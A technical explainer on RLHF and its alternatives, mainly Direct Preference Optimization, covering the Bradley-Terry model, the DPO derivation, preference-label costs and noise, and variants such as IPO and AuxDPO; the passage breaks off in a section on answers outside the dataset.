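# Direct Preference Optimization and reinforcement pretraining as alternatives to RLHF

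## RLHF and the part human preference data plays in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT late that year, and most developers of chat models have used some form of it since. The judgements are expensive to collect and people often disagree about them, so researchers have looked for ways to do without parts of the procedure. Two proposed replacements are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the judgements, and reinforcement pretraining, which applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text and uses the text itself to check the model's predictions. How much of RLHF each one replaces depends on the role the judgements play in it.

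### From predicting text to choosing what to say

A language model is first trained to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to put more probability on whichever token actually came next. They minimise −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), averaged over the text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, produced George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute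 for AI made by training Llama further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The first step from a pretrained model to an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on prompts paired with good answers, and counts the loss only on the answers. InstructGPT used about 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and a fair amount of skill, but every example needs a good answer, and the loss contains no information about which other answers would have been worse.

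No amount of pretraining text can determine what a model ought to say. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model should know about the misconception without asserting it, whereas a perfect imitator of human text would assert it in roughly half of its answers. More data does not help, because the model has already learned both the false statement and the true one, and fitting the text more closely only reproduces the split more exactly. Similarly, the paper argues that a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes in order to fix them, but should write code like the rare programmer who doesn't make them.

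A model can imitate many behaviours from its pretraining text, so something outside that text has to select among them. One option is a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. Demonstrations in SFT can also guide the selection, but comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one, and a comparison also identifies an answer to move away from. The label is only relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong.

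### The RLHF pipeline

After SFT, the developers give the model a prompt x and sample two answers, y₁ and y₂. A labeller reads both and picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser) form a preference pair.

This leaves a pile of choices, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

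P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where ≻ reads "beats" and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters: adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, a property that the derivation of DPO relies on.

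The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that the standard setup applies one probability model to every comparison, regardless of who made it. The model therefore can't distinguish labellers who are evenly split between two firm opinions from labellers who choose at random. In both cases each answer is preferred 50% of the time, so the model assigns the two answers equal reward.

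The developers then fit a reward model r_φ to the pairs, where φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single score. The loss on each pair is

−log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

which falls as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. From here on the reward model stands in for the labellers, and it can score any number of answers that no person has ever read.

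In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes towards higher scores. The objective is

maximise over π:  E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here π is the policy, the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y sampled from the policy. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each answer's score. If β is 0.1, an answer ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference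 model loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping this KL penalty. Without it, the policy can produce text unlike anything the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or its output can narrow to a handful of high-scoring answers.

Sampling an answer involves a series of discrete choices that gradients cannot pass through, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to train the policy. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of answers, and a learned value function estimates at each token how much reward to expect. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, but it stops adjusting a token once its probability has moved in the intended direction by more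 than a set fraction of its value at the start of the batch. A run therefore involves four large networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), which accounts for much of RLHF's reputation for being cumbersome.

RLHF still worked very well. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al.), the InstructGPT paper, found that human evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had started from. According to Lambert, the reward model for this result was trained on comparisons for only 33,000 prompts, and the PPO stage used 31,000 prompts.

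### GRPO and verifiable rewards

One later development that matters for reinforcement pretraining is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. GRPO removes PPO's value function. Instead, the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The rest of the algorithm, including the cap on how far a probability may move, follows PPO closely.

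Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. In Lambert's example, the prompt is to sum all primes below 20, and the checker extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For code, the checker runs unit tests. The term dates from the Tülu 3 work of late 2024, which applied the method to only about 10,000 prompts. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 then made it the main way of training reasoning models. RLVR needs a checker instead of preference labels, and no checker exists for a request like "explain opportunity cost", because good and poor explanations differ in clarity and completeness, which a program can't look up. Reinforcement pretraining extends the idea by treating the next stretch of ordinary text as the known solution.

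### What labels cost, and how far to trust them

Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgement by a frontier model costs less than a cent. Teams usually buy the data from vendors. A smaller contract costs around $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. The labels work best when the compared answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a new generation of models needs a new round of labelling.

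Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, reach a similar price by a different method. They divide the at least $60,000 that crowdworkers received for a 2022 dataset by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 per sample. Their own synthetic pairs, for which one model wrote the conversations and another chose the preferred response in each pair, cost about one cent each for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. The human figure is probably low because it counts only wages, at 2022 rates.

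Even paid raters often disagree about which response is better. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, one of the most widely used public sets, raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarisation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong in Anthropic's full dataset and 48% in SHP, a set built from Reddit, but below 4% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer. The two Anthropic figures seem inconsistent, but they would fit together if about three quarters of the comparisons were toss-ups and the rest were clear-cut. Raters would then agree about 63% of the time, and about 38% of labels would count as errors. Those errors would not come from careless labelling,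 because a toss-up has no correct label.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* whether some labels record a preference at all. They compared ratings that the same person gave to the same or nearly the same material. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs differed by 15 points or more out of 100. One rater scored an identical exchange ("Hello", followed by an offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of the pairs differed by that much. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of the same request.

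This error is systematic, which is more worrying than random error because random error would mostly average out over many raters. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would learn that leniency. However, these are scores for single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, with stable preferences likely wherever one answer is clearly better. No one has shown that filtering raters in this way yields a better reward model.

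### Four meanings of avoiding human preference data

The claim that a method avoids human preference data can mean at least four things, and it may be true in one sense but false in the others.

Calling a method an alternative to RLHF may mean that it has no reward model, the separate network that learns to score answers. Or it may mean that the method uses no reinforcement learning, so training runs on a fixed dataset with an ordinary loss and the policy never has to generate answers. Both meanings concern the training machinery, and a method can fit one without the other. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers, keep those the reward model scores highest and run SFT on them, so they use a reward model without reinforcement learning. RLVR uses reinforcement learning without a reward model. DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues published it, drops both by replacing the reward model's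 scores with the policy's own probabilities, but it still needs all the preference pairs.

A developer can claim to use no newly collected human labels while reusing a public dataset of human labels that somebody else paid for. The claim also holds if the developer uses a judge model, a trained language model that scores or compares another model's outputs. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers follows them better. Some pairs need no judge. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and a poem that follows an instruction to start each sentence with the letter g is preferred to a poem written without that instruction.

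The strictest definition allows no human preference data at any stage, including in the training of the models a method builds on. A judge model is usually a chat model that its developers have usually trained on human preferences at some point, so its judgments can reflect preferences that labellers expressed years earlier for a different product. Similarly, running RLVR on a chat model that has already been through RLHF leaves the influence of the earlier labels in place. A method meets this definition only if neither its reward nor its starting model derives from human preference data. Even then, the definition excludes only preference labels, since people still decide which text to train on, which problems to set and which results to call good.

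## How Direct Preference Optimization works

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023. It optimizes the same objective as RLHF, but in one stage and with a loss that resembles ordinary classification. For any given reward, a formula gives the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward and substituting the result into the loss used to train reward models gives a loss that trains the policy directly.

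### The best policy for a given reward

Take any reward r(x, y). In the RLHF objective, the reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit inside one average:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

minimise over π:  E[ log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] ) ]

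This is nearly the KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets. The only obstacle is that the expression isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum, called the partition function, is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

and the division gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

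The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so training can't change it. Since a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is π*.

The best policy, π*, is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. If β is 1, the scaled values are 0.8 and about 0.54 (0.2 × e). Dividing each by their total, 1.34, gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40 under π*. If β is 0.1, the second value grows to about 4,400 (0.2 × e^10), and π* produces the second answer practically every time.

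Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On this view, the KL penalty is what keeps the original model's fluency and variety in the result, rather than an extra safeguard added to the reward.

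The formula was hard to use, though, because nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids computing the sum by sampling answers and using reinforcement learning to move the policy gradually towards π*.

### Solving for the reward

DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

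r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

In the two-answer example, with β at 1, the log-ratios are log(0.60/0.80), about −0.30, and log(0.40/0.20), about 0.70. Each is lower than the original reward (0 and 1, respectively) by log 1.34, which cancels when we subtract one log-ratio from the other, so the difference is still 1.

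This equation links the labellers' choices to a policy that nobody has yet. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π*, and adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the loss RLHF uses to train a reward model, with the separate network's score r_φ(x, y) replaced by the implicit reward, β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people often think DPO trains only a policy, when it also fits a reward model. DPO doesn't need a second stage of reinforcement learning because every policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. Substituting the implicit reward into the formula for π* gives Z(x) = 1 and π* = π_θ.

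For each pair, the loss uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy and under the reference model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which any training program for language models already computes, and the loss itself takes a few lines of code. The answers come from the dataset, so the policy doesn't generate anything during training. A run holds two networks instead of PPO's four, and Lambert notes that computing the reference model's log-probabilities once beforehand roughly halves peak memory.

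### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

averaged over the pairs. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the two answers the wrong way round and small when the policy already separates them clearly.

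Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio log( π_θ / π_ref ) is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The model's preference probability is therefore σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. The weight is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. The table compares this pair with three other cases with the same β.

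| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Same values, wrong way round | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Clearly separated | +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the DPO loss, β limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, in place of a separate KL term. A preference probability of 95% requires a margin of 3, which is a gap of 30 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1 but only 6 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy satisfy a pair while staying closer to the reference model. For a given β, the loss depends only on this gap, so the chosen answer can become less likely than it was at the start. When β is 0.1, for example, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen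 answer and −6 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.5.

The weight matters a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler loss that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without any such weighting. A log-probability can fall without limit, and the model broke down. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about a girlfriend who hadn't replied to texts, it wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows.

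### Why the substitution loses no generality

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as β log( π / π_ref ) loses nothing relevant, even though a reward model can in principle assign any score to any answer and some scoring rules might not fit that form.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. They also lead to the same best policy, because the added amount multiplies the numerator of π* and its denominator, Z(x), by the same factor, which cancels. DPO therefore only needs to be able to express one reward from each group of equivalent rewards.

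The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward r. The result is equivalent to r because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. By the rearranged formula, the result also equals β log( π* / π_ref ), where π* is the best policy for r. So every group contains a reward of the required form, and a further argument shows that each group contains only one such reward. The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. The same reasoning covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several answers.

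Rafailov and colleagues also use the result to explain why PPO can be unstable. A learned reward model may be any member of a group, and the missing β log Z(x) then acts as an unknown offset for each prompt. The offset doesn't change which policy is best, but it adds noise to PPO's updates unless the value function or some other baseline removes it. DPO's reward already includes the offset.

The theorem covers which rewards DPO can express, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of preference pairs will find the right one. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs a case with three possible answers in which a policy minimises the DPO loss while giving 90% of its probability to an answer that the reference model never produces.

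The derivation also treats a whole answer as a single choice, whereas a language model picks one token at a time and PPO assigns credit to individual tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and Park (2024) resolved most of this mismatch in *From r to Q* by deriving DPO again at the token level. They showed that a model trained with DPO can assign some credit to individual tokens even though each label covers an entire answer.

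### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which was small even then.

The first task was to continue an IMDb film review in a positive tone. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 large (2019) fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the six pairings of each set of four gave 150,000 preference pairs. The classifier also served as the true reward in the evaluation, so the experiment could directly measure how well each method met RLHF's objective of high reward at a small distance from the reference model. The researchers recorded the reward and the distance every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different methods and settings.

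DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model from pairs. That version had no reward model error, so its shortfall must come from PPO failing to find the best policy for the true reward. This is the cleanest result in the paper, although it concerns one narrow task and depends on how well the researchers tuned PPO. They tested both an off-the-shelf implementation and one with normalised rewards and extra tuning.

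The second task was summarising Reddit posts. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and learned from human preference labels that an OpenAI team had published earlier. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make token choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve results, so the benefit seems to have come from the contrast with the rejected ones.

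A difference of four percentage points is small when a language model is the judge. To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare summaries without knowing which method had produced them. The volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 judgements. After accounting for two people judging most pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so DPO was probably better than this PPO model, but by an uncertain amount.

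The check also showed that the result depended on the wording of the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's in 47% of the same comparisons, which would have made PPO the winner. When they also asked for conciseness, the figure rose to 54%. They used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 67% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time.

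The researchers then had the same two models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had seen in preference training. Against the dataset's reference summaries, DPO had a win rate of 0.36 at temperature 0 and 0.31 at temperature 0.25, while PPO had 0.26 and 0.23. Both models usually lost, as one would expect from models trained on Reddit posts. PPO had also been trained on unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO can't use. This could have helped PPO generalise better than DPO, but in this test it didn't.

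For the third task, dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected response. No suitable SFT model existed, so they made the reference model by fine-tuning Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen responses. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the chosen ones in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on them. It did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, in which the model generates 128 responses to every question and a reward model picks one.

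This task includes no real comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, but they found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. That failure is better evidence of a problem with that particular model than with PPO. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO instead, which is defensible because both methods seek a high score from a reward model.

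The paper's samples also show how low the standard of responses was. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method" and explained it at length. GPT-4 preferred the response the human labeller had chosen, "11", calling it direct and accurate. Asked how the United States entered the Second World War, the DPO model wrote several fluent sentences about a "coalition of the willing" and never mentioned Pearl Harbor.

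### From paper to standard practice

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes three other methods from the same period that train on preferences without reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF, which came slightly before DPO, pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin and adds a term for imitating good answers. PRO learns from whole rankings of answers. RRHF also ranks several answers, but uses a reward model to do so. Unlike these methods, DPO derives its loss from the RLHF objective, and the derivation determines where the reference model and β appear.

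The machine learning conference NeurIPS named the DPO paper one of two runners-up for its main award in 2023 (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). DPO took a few months to come into practical use because, according to Lambert, people first had to find suitable data and discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β showed in October 2023 that DPO worked, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B later used it too.

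Lambert also reports that several later comparisons found that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO, but that developers still use DPO because it is simple and because the data usually matters more than the algorithm. Developers now often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, that were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

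### What DPO removes from RLHF

DPO removes the separate reward model and, in practice, reinforcement learning. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, still class it broadly as offline reinforcement learning because it optimizes the same objective using data collected in advance. They also point to a drawback of DPO, which is that the policy doesn't explore during training. A policy trained with PPO tries new answers and learns how they score, so it may find better ones than the dataset contains.

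DPO still requires preference pairs. For summarisation and dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues needed no new human labels for training because they reused ones that other teams had collected. Anyone training a reward model could have reused the same datasets, so this was not an advantage of DPO.

The IMDb experiment, by contrast, used no human preference labels at any stage. GPT-2 had never been through RLHF, and the pairs came from a classifier that only tells positive text from negative. The experiment therefore meets even the strictest definition of avoiding human preference data, but only because an existing program could measure its goal. The DPO loss takes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, regardless of who or what decided which was which. For part of OLMo 3's training data, the developers took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected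 ones from a model with 0.6 billion, without having anyone compare them.

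## What DPO assumes, and what happens when the assumptions fail

DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the language model can represent the best policy, and the preference pairs cover the answers that the trained model will give. People who use DPO also tend to assume that a growing margin between the chosen and rejected answers means the chosen answer is becoming more likely. Any of these assumptions can fail, and some of the failures affect RLHF too.

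### Ties, cycles and disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. A labeller who finds two answers equally good still has to pick one, and DPO then trains the policy to favour that answer over the other. Developers usually discard such pairs. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Meta discarded pairs of similar quality when training Llama 3, and the developers of Qwen2 paired the best of several sampled answers with the worst.

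Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training on the discarded pairs. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model, but it also kept the policy closer to that model. Summarisation showed the same pattern. The closeness is expected in theory, because if labellers split evenly between two answers, the best policy keeps the ratio of the answers' probabilities the same as in the reference model.

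The researchers then replaced Bradley-Terry with older models that include ties. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes a judge notices a difference only above some threshold α, so the probability of a win drops from σ(margin) to σ(margin − α). With α set to ln 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Under this loss, tied pairs pull the margin towards zero, and adding them no longer hurts performance. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) avoids the problem by training on single answers marked good or bad, so two equally good answers can get the same mark.

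Ties are fairly easy to fix. The assumption that every answer has a single score is harder to fix. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each lead is worth 1 point of reward, so A leads C by 2 points and should win 88% of the time. If A actually wins 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, even though the ranking is consistent. Pooling labellers who disagree can make the ranking itself inconsistent. If a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score.

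Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the problem by adding the log-odds around each triangle of answers (A over B, B over C, C over A). The sum is 1 in the first example and about 2.1 in the cycle. They call the average squared sum over random triangles the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry scores exist. They prove that if preferences and scores stay within certain bounds, DPO's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least an amount proportional to the triangle-curl, however large the model is.

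None of this is a reason to prefer RLHF, whose reward model also gives each answer a single score. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry, if the reward model's loss has a minimum. Both methods also favour the majority's preferences when raters disagree. Liu and colleagues describe several DPO variants that counter this. MinMax-DPO, for example, picks the policy that minimises the largest regret of any subgroup of raters.

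### Near-certain preferences and IPO

When labellers always prefer one answer to another, the reward model's loss has no minimum, because a preference probability of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty therefore constrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty.

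This is the usual case. Datasets commonly hold a single pair of answers for each prompt, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes, and with one label per pair the observed preference is always 100%. Collecting more labels only partly fixes this, because if 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will still all choose it about half the time.

In theory, RLHF has the same flaw. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and so helps regularise the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this regularisation because it does not train a separate reward model. The weight on each pair shrinks but never reaches zero, so the margin grows indefinitely unless training stops early.

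Their repair is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It maximises the policy's probability of beating a rival answer, minus the usual KL penalty. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no preference is strong enough to overwhelm the penalty. The loss on each pair is

( log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

so IPO aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios. If β is 0.1, the target is 5. A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has already reached it and IPO leaves it alone, while DPO would go on widening the gap. If the gap grows past 5, IPO narrows it again.

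When two answers are equally likely under the reference model and everyone prefers the first, DPO ends up giving the first all the probability at any β. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 99% when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10.

IPO has limits of its own, and the original experiments used only three or four possible answers. How good an answer looks depends on the answers it is compared with, so the result changes with how developers sample them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near its original value.

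### Rewards the model cannot express

The derivation of DPO assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, the same parameters determine all of these probabilities, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that if the network can't express the true reward, DPO finds the closest fit among the rewards the network can express. Which fit is closest depends on which answers the labellers compared most often.

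Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly. If nearly all of them compare A with C, DPO raises θ to make A more likely than C, which also makes B, the best answer, less likely. The table gives the results when β is 1.

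| Comparisons in the data | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Nearly all A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Nearly all A against B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

With a correct reward model, RLHF could not do worse than the reference model here. The reference model has no KL penalty, so another policy can match it on the RLHF objective only by earning at least as much reward.

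Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, and a penalty restricts them to reward changes that wouldn't alter the policy RLHF learns. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of chat answers ranked by GPT-4, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. DPO raised the model's accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, IPO raised it to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when they trained on pairs from MMLU-Pro itself, where DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

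Those are large gains from a small change to the loss, but exam accuracy is a poor proxy for what people prefer, and the scores alone don't show that misspecification was limiting DPO. It's also unclear how well a one-parameter example applies to a network with 8 billion parameters. Wills and colleagues prove that this kind of error, unlike triangle-curl, can shrink towards zero as the network that scores the answers grows. But some misfit will always remain, because the number of possible answers far exceeds the number of parameters in any real model.

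### Answers outside the dataset

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, any probability the dataset's answers lose overall goes to answers outside the dataset. The loss is the same whether those answers are good or gibberish.

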